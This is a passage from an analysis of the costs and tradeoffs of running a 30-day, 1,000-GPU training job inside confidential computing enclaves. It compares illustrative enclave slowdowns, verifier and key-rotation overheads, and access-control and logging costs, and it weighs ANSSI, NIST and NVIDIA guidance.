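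Skipping updates to save money is unsafe. Cyberus Technology, which sells security software, summarizes a report of 58 known flaws in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP up to mid-2024, 53% of them linked to firmware. CENSUS's *Operationalizing Confidential Computing* argues that verification requires continuing engineering work as hardware and software change. CENSUS is a security consultancy and could profit from that work, but NVIDIA's version requirements support its argument.

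**The verifier** has to be available whenever a machine starts. ANSSI warns that if the tenant runs its key service outside the cloud, a failure of the cloud, the key service or the link between them can stop the whole system. A training job is less exposed because machines that are already running can usually continue without the verifier. But if a machine crashes during an outage and leaves 1,000 GPUs idle at $3 an hour each, the delay costs $3,000 an hour. A verifier that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in 30 days, which would waste at most $2,160 at that rate. A second verifier reduces this risk but gives attackers another key-releasing system to target.

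Jobs may also restart more often, because Microsoft's confidential GPU machines do not support live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server, or updates that preserve the machine's memory. Host maintenance that would only pause an ordinary machine may interrupt the job. With checkpoints every two and a quarter hours, an unplanned stop loses just over an hour of work on average, or about $3,400 on the 1,000 GPUs.

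Staff who replace keys in Bartock and colleagues' design may also have to update two separate release policies. The tenant must either keep the old keys for as long as it needs the checkpoints they protect or re-encrypt those checkpoints. If the job saved 1.3 TB every two and a quarter hours and the tenant kept everything for 30 days, re-encrypting the resulting 416 TB at 10 GB per second would take about 12 hours. Re-encryption would not protect any copies an attacker had already taken along with the old key.

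### Finding faults without GPU profiling

Engineers normally diagnose slow training with a profiler, which records how long each operation takes on the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that confidential mode disables this recording because it could leak information from protected memory. The usual GPU timers also become unreliable and can return negative times.

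Staff can still time whole training steps, record activity on the CPU and trace system calls. If one machine is slow, they can replace it with a spare and see whether the problem disappears. This may show which machine is at fault, but not whether the cause is a GPU, a driver or a slow exchange.

Engineers can also run the same code with artificial data on an unprotected machine, where the profiler works, but a fault caused by confidential mode itself will not appear there. A GPU debugging mode restores some timing information but slows the machine. A strict verifier should also refuse to release the real model's key to a machine in that mode.

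An unsolved fault that made every step 5% longer for ten days would cost $36,000, because the 1,000 GPUs would need another 12 hours to finish the same work.

### What access controls and logs cost

Access controls and audit logs do not usually slow the GPUs much, but they take staff time. The estimates below are for a 30-day run on 1,000 GPUs in 125 machines and assume that staff cost $150 an hour. The amounts are illustrative, not market data.

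| Expense | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | 20 requests a day, each taking 20 minutes of staff time | $30,000 |
| Narrower permissions | 160 hours to set up and correct | $24,000 |
| Log storage | 1,000 entries of 500 bytes per second on each machine, stored for a year at $0.02 per GB per month | $39,000 |
| Investigating alerts | One person on duty at all times | $108,000 |
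| Total | | $201,000 |

The largest expense is staff to respond to alerts. At half an hour per alert, one person on duty at all times, in shifts, can investigate 48 a day. If there are more, the tenant has to hire more people, improve the alerts or leave some unread. Reducing log storage would save much less and might remove evidence that an investigation needs.

Delays can add to these costs. If the whole job waits 20 minutes for someone to approve a restart, the idle GPUs cost $1,000. A missing permission that stops the job for an hour costs $3,000. The tenant can avoid some delays by approving restarts in advance, as long as the job uses the same signed software and settings.

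### A budget for a 30-day training run

At $3 an hour, the 1,000 GPUs cost:

1,000 GPUs × 30 days × 24 hours × $3 = $2.16 million

If an enclave makes the run 13% longer, as in Confidential AI's test of a dense model on one machine, the extra rental costs $280,800 and training finishes almost four days later. The next table shows the effect of other slowdowns.

| Increase in running time | Extra rental | Basis |
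|---|---|---|
| 2% | $43,200 | Hypothetical low figure |
| 13% | $280,800 | Confidential AI's dense model in bf16 |
| 27% | $583,200 | Verma and Drean's full fine-tuning on B300s |
| 48% | $1,036,800 | Verma and Drean's LoRA fine-tuning on H200s |
| 100% | $2,160,000 | Hypothetical job held back by its network |

Staff and setup add to this cost. Suppose two engineers need three months to build the system, at a cost of $144,000, and maintaining it during the run takes another $24,000 of staff time. If the run takes 13% longer, the first run would cost about $449,000 more than an unprotected one. Later runs would cost about $305,000 more if they could reuse the system. A surcharge like Google's would add to the rental bill for the whole of the longer run. A 10% surcharge and a 13% longer run would together raise that bill by 24.3%, or about $525,000.

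Access controls and logs cost $201,000, which equals the rental cost of a 9.3% slowdown. If the enclave slows training by more than that, it costs more than the other two controls together, even before counting staff and setup. A tenant that trusts its provider but has shared passwords and no one reading alerts should buy access controls and logs first. This is probably true even at a 2% slowdown, because an enclave does little against an attacker who is already inside the job.

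If the provider is the main concern, better logs are a poor substitute for an enclave, so the tenant should compare the enclave's cost with that of renting from a provider it trusts more. At a 13% slowdown, the more trusted provider could charge up to $3.39 per GPU-hour before it cost more than an enclave at the cheaper provider, or about $3.62 with the first run's staff and setup costs included.

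Whether an enclave is worth its cost also depends on the value of the model. If the model's theft would cost the tenant $20 million, an enclave costing $280,800 would have to reduce the chance of theft by at least 1.4 percentage points to pay for itself. No available evidence shows whether an enclave would reduce it by that much.

### Why official and vendor advice differs

ANSSI advises customers to adopt confidential computing only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs. It notes that cloud providers often supply some of the first software to run inside a confidential virtual machine and do not always let customers inspect it. In October 2025, ANSSI considered it impossible to attest every stage of startup on the confidential virtual machines then on sale. It also warns that customers lose most of the benefit if they send their data to the provider's ordinary databases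 or let the provider manage the keys.

ANSSI still recommends turning the protection on as an extra layer of defense. Its cost warning applies mainly to tenants who want to rely on enclaves to protect them from the provider and must therefore build the whole system for verification and key release.

Bartock and colleagues are more favorable in their 2026 draft for NIST. They argue that enclaves make it much harder for the provider's software to reach valuable models and private data, provided the machine is fully updated and attested. They also say that tenants can automate the checks without greatly affecting performance, but give no measurements. One of the three authors works for Intel, whose products are used in the draft's example. The example runs a model that is already trained, and it stores passwords in unencrypted files to keep the demonstration simple, so it does not show what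 a secure training system would cost to operate.

NVIDIA bases its favorable account on the inference measurements described earlier, which it summarizes as up to 98% of normal performance. It promises protection without code changes, but adds that this applies to many supported workloads and that customers still have to use a supported configuration.

NIST, NVIDIA and ANSSI all consider attestation essential but differ on how much of the work they count. NIST and NVIDIA mainly describe what a correctly configured system can do, while ANSSI includes the effort of building one and the risk of getting it wrong. ANSSI's advice is the better guide for a large training job, because such a job needs many machines to work together for weeks, and neither NIST nor NVIDIA tests this.

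Supporters of confidential computing share some of ANSSI's concerns. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security practitioner's blog, endorses the technology but says its attestation infrastructure "does not work at scale." Some of ANSSI's objections may weaken as providers give customers more control over what runs in their machines, but a tenant should test the full update and recovery process before paying for 1,000 GPUs.
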